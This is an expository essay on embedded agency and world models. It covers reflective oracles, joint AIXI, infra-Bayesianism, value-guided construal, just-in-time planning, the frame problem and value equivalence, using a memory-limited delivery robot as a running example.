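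Once the class includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy outside the class. Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. When player 1's new strategy joins the class, player 2's beliefs change, and so may player 2's best response. If that response is missing too, adding it changes player 1's beliefs, and so on. A solution has to be a fixed point, a class that already contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from it.

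Programs also can't avoid this circularity by simulating each other. If player 1 runs player 2's program to see what it will do, and that program runs player 1's, neither run ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to find the poisoned cup by working out what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

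### Oracles that toss a coin

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Each question to a reflective oracle has the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The program may toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. If a program has some chance of running forever without any output, the oracle can divide that probability among the possible outputs.

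A contrary program asks an oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would therefore always be wrong. The only consistent behaviour is to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and at exactly that probability the oracle may give either answer. Similarly, if a contrary construction team had two possible routes and consulted such an oracle, a map that gave each route a probability of 1/2 would be accurate.

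In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. A player with a reflective oracle in effect asks it which side has the higher expected reward. If one side is better, the oracle gives that side. If they are equal, the oracle answers at random and the player follows its answer. An ordinary Bayesian player never has a positive reason to randomise, but here the oracle supplies the mixed play that the equilibrium requires.

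This is also how the construction avoids earlier proofs that the problem had no good solution. Nachbar's impossibility theorems (1997, 2005) apply to classes in which every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart that makes only moves the randomiser had a fair chance of making. The oracle-based class contains randomising strategies with no such counterpart. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that adding small random amounts to the rewards makes exact ties practically impossible, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow rewards to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can assign missing probability freely enough to make the ties exact, which is a sound reply but makes the solution look rather delicate.

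Leike and colleagues were the first to solve the grain of truth problem for a large class of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike, say that the 2016 version didn't quite state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Their class contains every strategy a computer can carry out, as well as best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. Thompson sampling leads players to one even if they know neither the rules nor that other players exist. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Bayesian agent of this kind, unlike AIXI, has a grain of truth even in a world that contains other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

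No program can compute a reflective oracle, though some are limit-computable, in the same sense as AIXI's actions. The agents have unlimited computing power, so they have no logical uncertainty. They must also all consult the same oracle, because two reflective oracles can break ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Reflective oracles show that realizability in games need not lead to contradiction, but an agent that uses them is still far too large to be embedded in anything.

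### Models that include the modeller

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a world-model that includes the learner. AIXI's hypotheses treat the agent's actions as inputs from outside the modeled world. A physical description of the delivery robot's building would instead include the robot itself, as a machine with wheels and four bits of memory. The robot then needs some way to tell which physical event in that machine is its own observation of a blocked door.

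Demski and Garrabrant describe one proposed structure for such a model, with three parts: what the agent knows about itself by introspection, a hypothesis about what the universe is like, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. They aren't sure this structure is right, and remark that it isn't how anyone imagines babies learning. Orseau and Ring's 2012 model goes further by treating the agent as nothing but a collection of bits inside the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

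A model of an agent and its environment together can be much smaller than a model of the environment alone. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. A hidden switch has two positions, and at each step the agent gets an unreliable reading of it. One action resets the switch at random, and the other leaves it as it is. A full model of the environment needs infinitely many states, because it has to predict the readings for any series of actions, including runs of any length that leave the switch alone while evidence about its position builds up. But the agent in the example runs a fixed program that never leaves the switch alone more than twice in a row, so a model of the agent and the switch together needs only finitely many states.

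The saving is less useful for planning than it looks. The small model predicts what the agent will do and see, but not what would happen if the agent left the switch alone a third time. An agent with only this model couldn't find out whether a different program would serve it better.

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own model is to model actions in the same way as observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It treats its whole history of actions and observations as a single string of symbols and predicts each symbol with AIXI's usual preference for short programs. Researchers had generally assumed that this approach fails, but nobody had analysed it in detail. The obstacle is the lack of realizability. Like AIXI, joint AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, so none of them correctly describes how the string arises. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume nothing about the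 actions and study the worst case.

Joint AIXI's predictor can fail even in one of the simplest possible environments, which returns each action as the next observation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the predictor never reliably assigns a probability near 1 to the observation matching the action. AIXI's ordinary predictor, which takes the actions as given, learns this pattern.

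A small technical change fixes much of this. Some programs stop producing output, so the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. If the predictor rescales them at each step to add up to 1, it eventually becomes certain of the right observations in every computable environment that involves no chance, whatever the actions are. It remains an open question whether anything similar is true when chance is involved.

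These results are narrower than the usual claim that an AIXI embedded in this way would behave badly. They show that troublesome sequences of actions exist, but joint AIXI might never choose one. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to act well in reasonable environments.

Meulemans and colleagues propose embedded universal predictive intelligence, a framework in which an agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. Its central component is the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that this predictor exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Agents that use it have a grain of truth about themselves as well as each other.

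Predicting itself changes what an agent does, because when it is uncertain about its own action, choosing one gives it evidence about the rest of the universe. Suppose two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. A dualistic agent treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own, so it defects. An embedded agent that recognises the similarity cooperates because it expects the other copy to make the same choice it does.

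Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for short programs encourages expectations of this sort, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two dissimilar agents. They also define a new solution for games, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Agents with a grain of truth converge on approximately such an equilibrium. It is subjective because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may stay false. Further conditions are needed for the agents to approach an equilibrium based on their actual similarity.

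### Hypotheses that leave most of the world open

All these repairs keep realizability by making the set of hypotheses richer. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the requirement instead. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, without assigning probabilities to the distributions themselves.

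If a hypothesis is a set of distributions, it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. The delivery robot might assume that each of the five doors on the first route is passable with probability 0.9, and allow any possibility for the other 95. The true distribution can belong to this set even if the robot could never represent it. Realizability now requires only that one of the agent's sets contain the true distribution. However, the agent can hope only for the utility that the worst distribution in that set would allow.

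The coin shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose an agent assumes only that the probability of heads is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4. This is true, and the agent refuses the bet that ruined the Bayesian because, whether it bets on heads or tails, its worst case is an average loss of 62.5 cents. But it also refuses bets it should take. If a dollar staked on heads won two dollars, the bet would be worth 50 cents on average with a fair coin. The agent turns it down because it would lose 25 cents on average if the probability of heads were 1/4.

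Planning for the worst case makes sense when an adversary is trying to make the agent's model fail, but it is wasteful otherwise. The choice of sets also matters a great deal, since the set of all possible distributions would certainly contain the true one but would give the agent almost no basis for choosing between actions. Kosoy has since extended the approach to naturalized induction under the name infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as a more extreme departure from AIXI than the one they study.

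### Can an ideal theory guide an agent that someone could build?

In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (AI Alignment Forum, 2018), nostalgebraist argued that theories like AIXI have almost nothing to offer embedded agents. Such theories define ideal behaviour as searching a whole class of practical strategies and following whichever does best, but the search itself is not in the class. For example, AIXI considers all computable hypotheses but is uncomputable, and a logical inductor matches all fast traders but is slower than they are.

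Any agent someone builds is one strategy in the class, and if it averages several models or prefers simple ones, it does so within that strategy. The ideal theory only describes how much better the agent would do if it could search the whole class, which it can't. Similarly, a strong chess player isn't even approximately consulting every possible player and giving more weight to those with better records, though someone who did might make the same moves.

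Demski and Garrabrant answer a simpler complaint of this kind with an imagined argument. A programmer objects that nobody would ever run a theorist's model, and the theorist replies that the model is for understanding something that also happens in programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant agree with the theorist. They accept that nobody can run AIXI, but object to its size because it makes AIXI too unlike an embedded agent.

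One reader defended ideal theories with another example from chess in the discussion below MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, where the objection first appeared. A player who could search every continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly. Nobody can do this, but searching a few moves ahead and evaluating the resulting positions works well and is plainly a cut-down version of the ideal. nostalgebraist replied that an ideal has many cut-down versions, some of them bad, and compared them to the different infinite series for π. The first ten terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give 3.04, while one of Ramanujan's formulas is correct to six decimal places after a single term. Both approximate π, so being an approximation to π can't be what makes one better than the other.

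This reply seems right, and it means that an agent's design isn't good merely because it approximates AIXI. But the claim that ideal theories have almost no content for real agents goes too far. The loss guarantee holds for two hypotheses as well as for infinitely many. A robot with somewhat more memory than the delivery robot could run 16 hypotheses with equal priors, and its designer would know in advance that its predictions would never fall more than four bits behind those of the best one. The designer would also know to check for the coin-watcher's mistake. The theory doesn't help the designer choose the 16 hypotheses, though, and if all of them leave out the doors on the robot's route, predicting almost as well as the best of them does the robot little good.

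## How can an agent decide what to attend to?

Ninety of the building's 100 doors lie on neither of the delivery robot's routes. The robot's best choice is the same whatever condition they are in, so it can ignore them at no cost. This leaves ten doors, or ten bits if the robot keeps one bit for each. Attention is this sort of choice: which parts of the world to represent for the task at hand. (The component of neural networks with the same name is something else.)

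The robot has four bits, so it still has to choose which of the ten doors to track. If it tracks four doors on the first route and takes the second route only when any of them is blocked, it delivers on 79% of days. If it tracks two doors on each route, it delivers on only 70%, the same as if it tracked just the two on the first route, because what it learns about the second route never improves its choice. If both first-route doors are passable, the second route is at best equally promising, and if one of them is blocked, the robot takes the second route anyway.

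With a fifth bit, the robot could track the whole first route and deliver 83% of the time, as often as a robot that knows every door. The five doors on the second route would then matter no more than the 90 doors on neither route. So a door's relevance depends on both the goal and what else the agent is tracking.

The robot's designer did most of the selecting by giving it a map with two routes. An agent in an unfamiliar situation has to do the selecting itself.

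### Value-guided construal

Most theories of planning assume that the agent has one complete representation of its task and saves effort by examining fewer sequences of actions. A chess player, for example, might look only a few moves ahead. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) point out that the player can also save effort by thinking about only part of the board. They use the term "construal" for a simplified version of a task that an agent builds in order to plan, and they call their theory of which construal to build "value-guided construal".

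The agent starts with a list of cause-effect relations, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_N$. In a living room, one relation might be that walking into the couch stops you, and another that pulling the coffee table moves it. Each relation gives a probability to every possible next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and an action $a$. A construal $c$ is a subset of the list, and the agent combines its members by multiplication:

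$$P_c(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{\phi \in c} \phi(s' \mid s, a).$$

For each state and action, dividing by $Z$ makes the products add up to 1. If any relation in the construal assigns probability 0 to a next state, the agent treats that state as impossible. The agent plans as though any relation left out of the construal didn't exist.

The agent computes the best plan for this simplified world, $\pi_c$, but has to carry it out in the real one. Someone whose construal includes the coffee table but not the couch may plan to drag the table across the room, and then back into the couch. The utility of the plan, $U(\pi_c)$, is therefore its expected utility in the real task. The cost of the construal, $C(c)$, is the number of relations in it. (This is a crude measure. Rate-distortion theory, which concerns the fewest bits needed for a given accuracy, would count bits instead.) The value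 of representation is the difference:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c).$$

Suppose that a shut door now delays the robot by 10 minutes, until a caretaker opens it, and that the robot loses one point of utility for every minute. Without delays, the first route takes 10 minutes and the second takes 12. One door on the first route is shut, and another shut door is on neither route.

| What the robot notices | Route it takes | Utility | Cost | VOR |
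|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shut door | First | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| The one on the first route | Second | −12 | 1 | −13 |
| The one on neither route | First | −20 | 1 | −21 |
| Both | Second | −12 | 2 | −14 |

The agent loses one point for each shut door it notices. Noticing the one on the first route saves eight points, but noticing the other saves nothing, so the best construal leaves the other door out.

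The robot can't always value doors one at a time like this. Suppose a door on the second route is also shut, so that route really takes 22 minutes. A robot that notices neither shut door takes the first route and arrives after 20 minutes. A robot that notices only the shut door on the first route switches to the second and arrives after 22, even though its model is more accurate. To find the best construal, an agent therefore has to compare whole sets of doors.

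### What people notice in mazes

Ho and colleagues tested whether people's construals resemble the best ones. In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a blue dot through twelve mazes. Every maze had the same cross-shaped walls in the center and seven obstacles in new positions. Participants could see everything from the start, so they only had to decide which obstacles to take into account. After each maze, the experimenters highlighted the obstacles one by one and asked participants to rate how aware they had been of each on an eight-point scale.

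To get the theory's predictions, Ho and colleagues scored all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles in each maze. They assumed that people usually pick one of the best construals, and that each extra point of value makes a construal about 22,000 times as likely to be picked. The predicted awareness of an obstacle is the total probability of the construals that include it.

People's ratings followed these predictions, rising by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each standard deviation increase in predicted awareness. The effect was nearly as large in a second experiment, where the obstacles vanished at the first move and participants had to plan the whole route beforehand.

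To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they pass, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes with obstacles that affected the choice of route but lay far from the best path. After each maze, they showed 78 people two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze and how sure they were. Value-guided construal predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

Two control groups took the same memory test without having planned a route. One group of 88 people looked at the mazes for as long as the planners had, but only as patterns on which a red dot might appear. The other group, of 80 people, followed a trail of breadcrumbs along the exact path a planner had taken. After Ho and colleagues allowed for how well both control groups remembered each obstacle, the theory still explained part of the planners' memory.

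They also compared the theory with ten other predictors, including two search algorithms and several simple distances. They removed one predictor at a time and measured how much this worsened the statistical model's AIC, a standard score for comparing models. For accuracy in the specially designed mazes, removing value-guided construal worsened the score by 112, and removing any other predictor worsened it by at most 6. In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the participant's path mattered more. Removing it worsened the score by 1,080, compared with 499 for value-guided construal. The evidence for the theory is therefore strongest in the mazes built to test it, while in ordinary mazes much of what people report noticing is close to their path.

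### When inattention looks like a preference

If attention shapes plans, an observer might be able to infer what an agent ignores from its actions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. The method adds a bias for each kind of object to the value of a construal, which makes an agent more or less likely to include objects of that kind. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might always notice ice, while someone from southern California might tend to leave it out.

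In their simulation, a car gains 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car or 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Driving on ice loses no points, but the car slips sideways on it with probability 0.4. In one scene with two patches of ice, a driver with unlimited attention avoids both. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one of them, and a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

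Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method of inferring goals from behaviour, looks for the rewards that best explain an agent's actions. It normally assumes that the agent has a complete and accurate model of its task. Under that assumption, a driver who keeps crossing ice must either like ice or be erratic. Banerjee and colleagues applied the method to 100 drives by a simulated driver with a moderate bias, and allowed it to include a reward for driving on ice. The original driver crossed two patches about equally often, but the inferred driver crossed mostly one of them, behaved more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal. An observer who forgets that an agent's model is smaller than the world can therefore both misjudge its goals and fail to predict its behaviour.

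Their method recovered the biases about ice and cones well from 125 drives by each of 1,000 simulated drivers. It was less accurate for parked cars, because ignoring a parked car lowers a driver's reward so much that even a driver biased against noticing one usually includes it in their construal. They also tried the method in ten real traffic scenes, again with simulated drivers. These are favourable tests, since the method was given every driver's rewards and each driver kept one construal for the whole drive. They don't show whether the method works on people.

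In the traffic scenes, Banerjee and colleagues considered only construals that contain a single vehicle. A scene with 15 vehicles has 15 such construals but 32,768 subsets of vehicles. Their shortcut avoids a general difficulty with value-guided construal, which is the large number of possible construals.

### The regress

To score a construal exactly, an agent must calculate how the resulting plan would turn out in the real task, which requires the full model it was trying to do without. Ho and colleagues' procedure takes every subset of the obstacles, computes the best plan for it, and evaluates that plan in the complete maze. With 100 doors there would be 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. An agent that already had the full model would do better to plan with it once. An agent could first decide which construals are worth scoring, but it would then need a way to make that decision, and so on.

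Ho and colleagues say their procedure describes what ideal attention would achieve, not how people think, and they leave open how people come close to that ideal. A designer could also run the procedure once on a large computer and build the result into a small agent. But the regress is a problem for an agent that has to choose its own construal in a new situation.

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem and mention two earlier ways around it. An agent could learn from experience to estimate how useful a construal will be, but such estimates don't carry over easily to new tasks. Or it could look for the best plan it can find within a time limit, but it may waste much of that time on construals it then discards. In their own just-in-time model, the agent doesn't choose a construal before planning.

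### Building the model while planning

In a maze, the just-in-time model begins with only the dot, the goal and the central walls. It then goes through four steps again and again:

1. *Simulate.* Plan a path that takes account of the obstacles represented so far, and imagine moving one step along it.
2. *Look ahead.* Check the next step of the path against the maze, which is still in view.
3. *Encode.* If an obstacle is in the way, add it to the representation and plan a new path from that point.
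4. *Forget.* Let obstacles drop out at random, so that those the simulation needed long ago are the least likely to remain.

The model adds an obstacle to its representation only when a plan runs into it, so it doesn't need to work out in advance which obstacles are relevant. The construal is whatever the representation contains at the end.

Suppose the building's lobby had a panel with a light for each of the 100 doors. The robot could imagine taking the first route and check the lights for that route's doors in order. If all five doors were passable, it would take that route. If it found a blocked one, it would stop checking and take the second route. It would check about four lights on an average day, and it would never check the lights for the 90 doors that are on neither route. It would only have to remember its place on the route and its decision, which fits in four bits. It would deliver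 83% of the time, as often as if it knew which of the 100 doors were passable.

This works because leaving out an obstacle can only make a path look shorter than it is. If the shortest path in a simplified maze is also clear in the real maze, no real path can be shorter, so the agent doesn't need to check the remaining obstacles. The just-in-time model doesn't quite have this guarantee, because it chooses paths partly at random and replans from the middle of its imagined journey. But the same reasoning explains how it can plan well after checking so few obstacles.

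By the same reasoning, the model would miss things that could help the robot but never get in the way of its plans. For example, a lift that the robot doesn't know about might save it five minutes, but the robot would have no reason to look at it.

Chen and colleagues compared both theories with Ho and colleagues' data, including two experiments in which participants had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it. Those two experiments recorded what people looked at while they planned, rather than what they remembered afterwards. Chen and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through an array of obstacles and then took a memory test. The table gives the correlation between each theory's predictions and what people did.

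| Measure | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of maze obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Obstacles revealed, first set of mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Obstacles revealed, specially designed mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Recall, falling ball | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recall, falling ball, scenes built to separate the theories | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The recall results for the mazes and the first falling-ball experiment hardly favour either theory, because the two make almost the same predictions there. The last experiment, with 50 people, used two kinds of obstacle to tell the theories apart. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles, but it would have landed in the same bin, out of five, without them. It had only about an even chance of hitting the others, but a hit would change the bin. Value-guided construal implies that people will remember the obstacles that could change the result. Instead,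 people better remembered the ones the ball was certain to hit, as the just-in-time model predicts.

People therefore seem to represent the objects that the ball hits in their mental simulation, whether or not those objects affect the outcome. Simply looking at the scene doesn't explain this. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used pairs of almost identical scenes, and the ball hit a particular object in only one scene of each pair. People remembered that object better than chance only if the ball hit it. But the correlation of −0.65 is weaker evidence against Ho and colleagues' theory than it seems, because they had applied the theory only to planning. Chen and colleagues had to extend it to falling balls, and a different extension might do better.

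A comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests which method would suit an artificial agent, whether or not people use it. They ran several methods in 40 random mazes and scored each by the length of the path it found, with one penalty for every position it examined while searching and another for every obstacle it represented. The just-in-time model did best for most sizes of the two penalties. Value-guided construal did best only when there was no search penalty and the obstacle penalty was low. When the search penalty was high and the obstacle penalty was low, a planner that represented everything did best, presumably because it never had to plan again after meeting an unexpected obstacle. For an agent as short of memory as the delivery robot, these results favour the just-in-time model.

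They depend on two assumptions that Chen and colleagues state. The first is that interactions are local, meaning that things affect each other only when they are close together. If a switch at the far end of the building locked every door on the first route at six o'clock, a robot imagining its way along the route at half past five would have no reason to think of the switch. The second is that the scene stays in view, so the agent can use the world as a memory. Without the panel in the lobby, the robot would again have to choose four doors.

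The tasks were also easier than most real situations, because only one dot or ball moved and the instructions told people which object to follow. Chen and colleagues accept that a fuller model would have to explain how people set up their representation in an arbitrary scene.

### The frame problem

Setting up the representation is a much older difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces it to a technical puzzle that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, when many AI researchers wanted robots to reason in formal logic. Suppose a robot knows that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If the robot paints a box blue and then carries it into the garden, it can't deduce that the box is still blue, because it doesn't know that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

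The robot also needs a statement, called a frame axiom, that moving an object doesn't change its colour. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a robot with 20 actions and 100 properties to track would need nearly 2,000 of these statements. A single rule that everything stays the same unless there is reason to think otherwise would be much better. But in ordinary logic, new information never cancels an old conclusion, so ordinary logic can't express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions. Researchers developed other logics that allow such rules, and according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

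The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor took over the name for a broader question: how can an agent tell which of its beliefs an action affects, without going through them all? Fodor called this difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The teapot stays where it was, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. Many programs update only what the action directly concerns, which is quick, but they miss that the spoon has moved.

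To consider only what is relevant, the robot has to recognise its context, because relevance depends on it. It matters that the cup is now easy to fill if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. But to recognise its context, the robot must already know which features of the situation are relevant to recognising it. Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued that this leads to a regress of contexts. It resembles the regress of scoring construals, except that Dreyfus's robot has no list of things to choose from.

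Some defenders of AI reply that people overlook things too, so a robot needs only a rough cut-off that works about as well as theirs. Fodor answers that this leaves open where the cut-off should be. He is right that it is not a theory of relevance, but a workable cut-off may exist without such a theory, and people evidently manage with one. Lormand (1998) writes in *Frame Problem* that the philosophers' objections are only superficially related to the original puzzle. That may be so, but the objections are closer than the puzzle to what a small agent needs to know.

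### Can an algorithm decide what is relevant?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that algorithms can't fully solve this problem, even in principle. They use a distinction that the statistician Leonard Savage drew between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, someone has already defined every possibility. In a large world, problems are ill-defined, and an agent has to turn its situation into a definite problem before it can apply any method to it. Jaeger and colleagues hold that an algorithm never does this, because it always works within a small world that its programmers gave it. They offer several reasons why no further program could do the job:

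- nobody can list in advance all the features that might turn out to matter, and there may be infinitely many;
- relevant features have no property in common by which a program could recognise them;
- finding the right set of features to search is itself a search, which needs its own set of options, and so on without end.

Jaeger and colleagues think living things can decide what to attend to because they constantly have to keep themselves alive. This gives them goals of their own, which make some things matter to them. In their view, an algorithm can imitate this process but not fully capture it.

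Their point about listing features is a fair criticism of every model in this section so far. Value-guided construal begins with a list of cause-effect relations, the just-in-time model with a scene that someone has already divided into objects, and Banerjee and colleagues' method with a list of possible biases. These models address a large part of the computational problem by explaining how an agent can get by with a small part of a long list, but they don't explain where the list comes from.

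Listing the right properties is harder than it looks. Fodor invented a property to show this: a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, because each is no longer a fridgeon. Even the rule that most things stay the same works only for an agent whose list of properties is already sensible.

But the conclusion about algorithms seems too strong. An algorithm that can't capture relevance completely may still pick out relevant things well enough to plan, and living things don't do it perfectly either. The regress must also stop somewhere for living things. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that an organism may inherit its sense of what is good or bad for it from the successes and failures of earlier generations. A program could likewise start with dispositions from training or from earlier versions of itself.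 Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the program's goals still came from outside, so it was only imitating an organism. This might matter to whether the program is a true agent, but it hardly affects whether the program notices what is relevant.

Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, arguing that if mathematics can't be completely formalised, we shouldn't be surprised that the world can't be either. But people and programs have proved a great many theorems despite incompleteness.

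### Writing a small model on demand

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same gap as Jaeger and colleagues, though it isn't a reply to them. Wong and colleagues observe that the usual probabilistic models of human reasoning can handle only the factors their designers included. People can also consider other factors, such as a holiday when explaining a traffic jam or an injured player when predicting a match. Wong and colleagues propose that people build a small new model for each question, and they wrote a program that does this.

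The program answers questions about short stories, such as who will win a canoe race given some earlier results. A language model first translates the facts and the question into code, with gaps where the background knowledge should go. It then describes in English which other factors are likely to matter and how they depend on each other: for instance, that stronger athletes tend to row faster. From this description it writes a small probabilistic program, which specifies the possible causes and their chances of producing each result. A standard algorithm then calculates the answer from the small program alone. If $K$ is everything the reasoner knows, $\tau$ the problem, $A$ the answer and $M$ the small model, the hope is that

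$$P(A \mid M) \approx P(A \mid \tau, K).$$

The language model can't check this, because it would have to do the calculation on the right-hand side, which the small model is meant to avoid. Instead, it avoids the regress by guessing, much as a person might. It generates several candidate descriptions and scores them by how suitable they seem.

Wong and colleagues tested the program on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first experiment, with 78 people, the stories explained how the relevant factors worked. In the second, with 80 people, the stories only named the main factors. In the third, 20 people made up new details that would change their predictions, such as injuries or performance-enhancing drugs, and another 20 judged nine stories containing such details. The program's answers were closer to people's than the same language model's answers were when it worked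 alone, with or without writing out its reasoning first. The program matched people's answers about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half.

This is some evidence that an algorithm can use factors that nobody listed for it in advance. The evidence is limited because the stories mentioned the injuries and drugs, so the program had to work out what they would affect but didn't have to come up with them. The language model was also given worked examples from the other two sports. And if its description leaves out something important, the final calculation can't reveal the omission, since it uses only what is in the small model.

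For an embedded agent, the more basic limitation is size. The final model is small, but the language model that writes it, Llama-3.1-70B, has 70 billion parameters. This method therefore reduces what an agent has to reason about at any one time, but not what it has to store. The delivery robot could never store a model that large, so it would still need someone else to choose its doors.

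## How coarse can a model be and still serve the agent's goal?

The delivery robot can ignore the 90 doors on neither of its routes, which leaves ten. This is still too many for four bits, since even an ideal code needs 4.69 bits on average to record which of the ten are open. But the robot only has to choose a route, so it only needs to know whether each of the two is passable. Each is passable with probability 0.59, and recording both facts takes two bits.

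This model is coarse, meaning that it treats many detailed states as one. The five doors on a route have 32 possible combinations, and the robot has one setting for the combination in which every door is passable and another for the other 31. It never has to remember all the doors, because it can start each day with both routes marked passable and change a route's mark when it learns of a blocked door. With these two bits it completes 83% of deliveries, the maximum possible, compared with 79% when it uses four bits to track four separate doors. It could even drop the second fact, though it would then set out on some days when neither route is passable.

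The two-bit model is too coarse to answer most other questions about the doors. Suppose the first route is blocked and the robot can ask a caretaker to repair one door. Its model gives all five doors the same probability of being blocked, 0.24, so it can only pick one at random, and the repair would reopen the route about 16% of the time. If the robot instead hears that a blocked door on the first route is open again, it can't tell whether another door there is still blocked.

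The robot's two spare bits are enough for most repairs on one route. It could record whether none, one or several of the first route's doors are blocked and, if only one is, which one. Combined with two possibilities for the second route, these seven make 14, which fit into the 16 settings of four bits. This record would identify the only door that needs repair on 80% of the days when the first route is blocked.

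### When two models are the same for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when an inaccurate model is good enough. Two models are value equivalent if planning with either one gives the same results for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

A value function gives every state a number, usually the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. Many planning methods start with a rough guess $v$ at these numbers and improve it with the Bellman operator. For a policy $\pi$, the operator turns $v$ into a new guess:

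$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the action the policy takes in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The new guess is the immediate reward plus the discounted old guess for the next state. Repeating this update leads to the true value of the policy from any starting guess. The agent's model supplies the rewards and the probabilities of the next states. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every policy $\pi$ and every function $v$ in the chosen sets.

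Suppose the robot sets out on the first route knowing nothing about its doors. It arrives with probability 0.59, stops at one of the first two doors with probability 0.19, or stops at a later door with probability 0.22. If $v$ is 1 for arriving and 0 for stopping anywhere, the update depends only on the 0.59. A model in which the robot arrives with probability 0.59 and otherwise stops at one of the first two doors is therefore false but value equivalent. A second function might give some value to stopping early, because the robot then has a shorter way back. Its update also depends on the 0.19, so only the true probabilities give the right result for both functions.

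Each function is a test that a model has to pass, so a smaller set of functions makes more models acceptable. A smaller set of policies has the same effect. If the robot never considers taking the second route, its model can contain anything about that route. Grimm and colleagues prove that shrinking either set never rules out a model that was acceptable before, and that only the true model is acceptable when the sets contain every policy and every function.

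They also prove that, among models of limited size, the one that predicts the environment most accurately may not be value equivalent, even when another one is. Suppose the robot had a single bit and used it to learn as much as possible about the building. Recording whether the first route is passable would give it 0.976 bits of information about the doors, while recording whether seven particular doors elsewhere are all passable would give it 0.999 bits, because the chance that all seven are passable is closer to one half. The robot would therefore record the state of the seven doors and learn nothing about its routes.

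According to Grimm and colleagues, value equivalence explains the success of several programs that plan with learned models, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and video games. *VPFlow* (2026) applies the principle to one goal at a time and lets a model predict the wrong state, as long as that state is as valuable as the correct one for reaching the goal.

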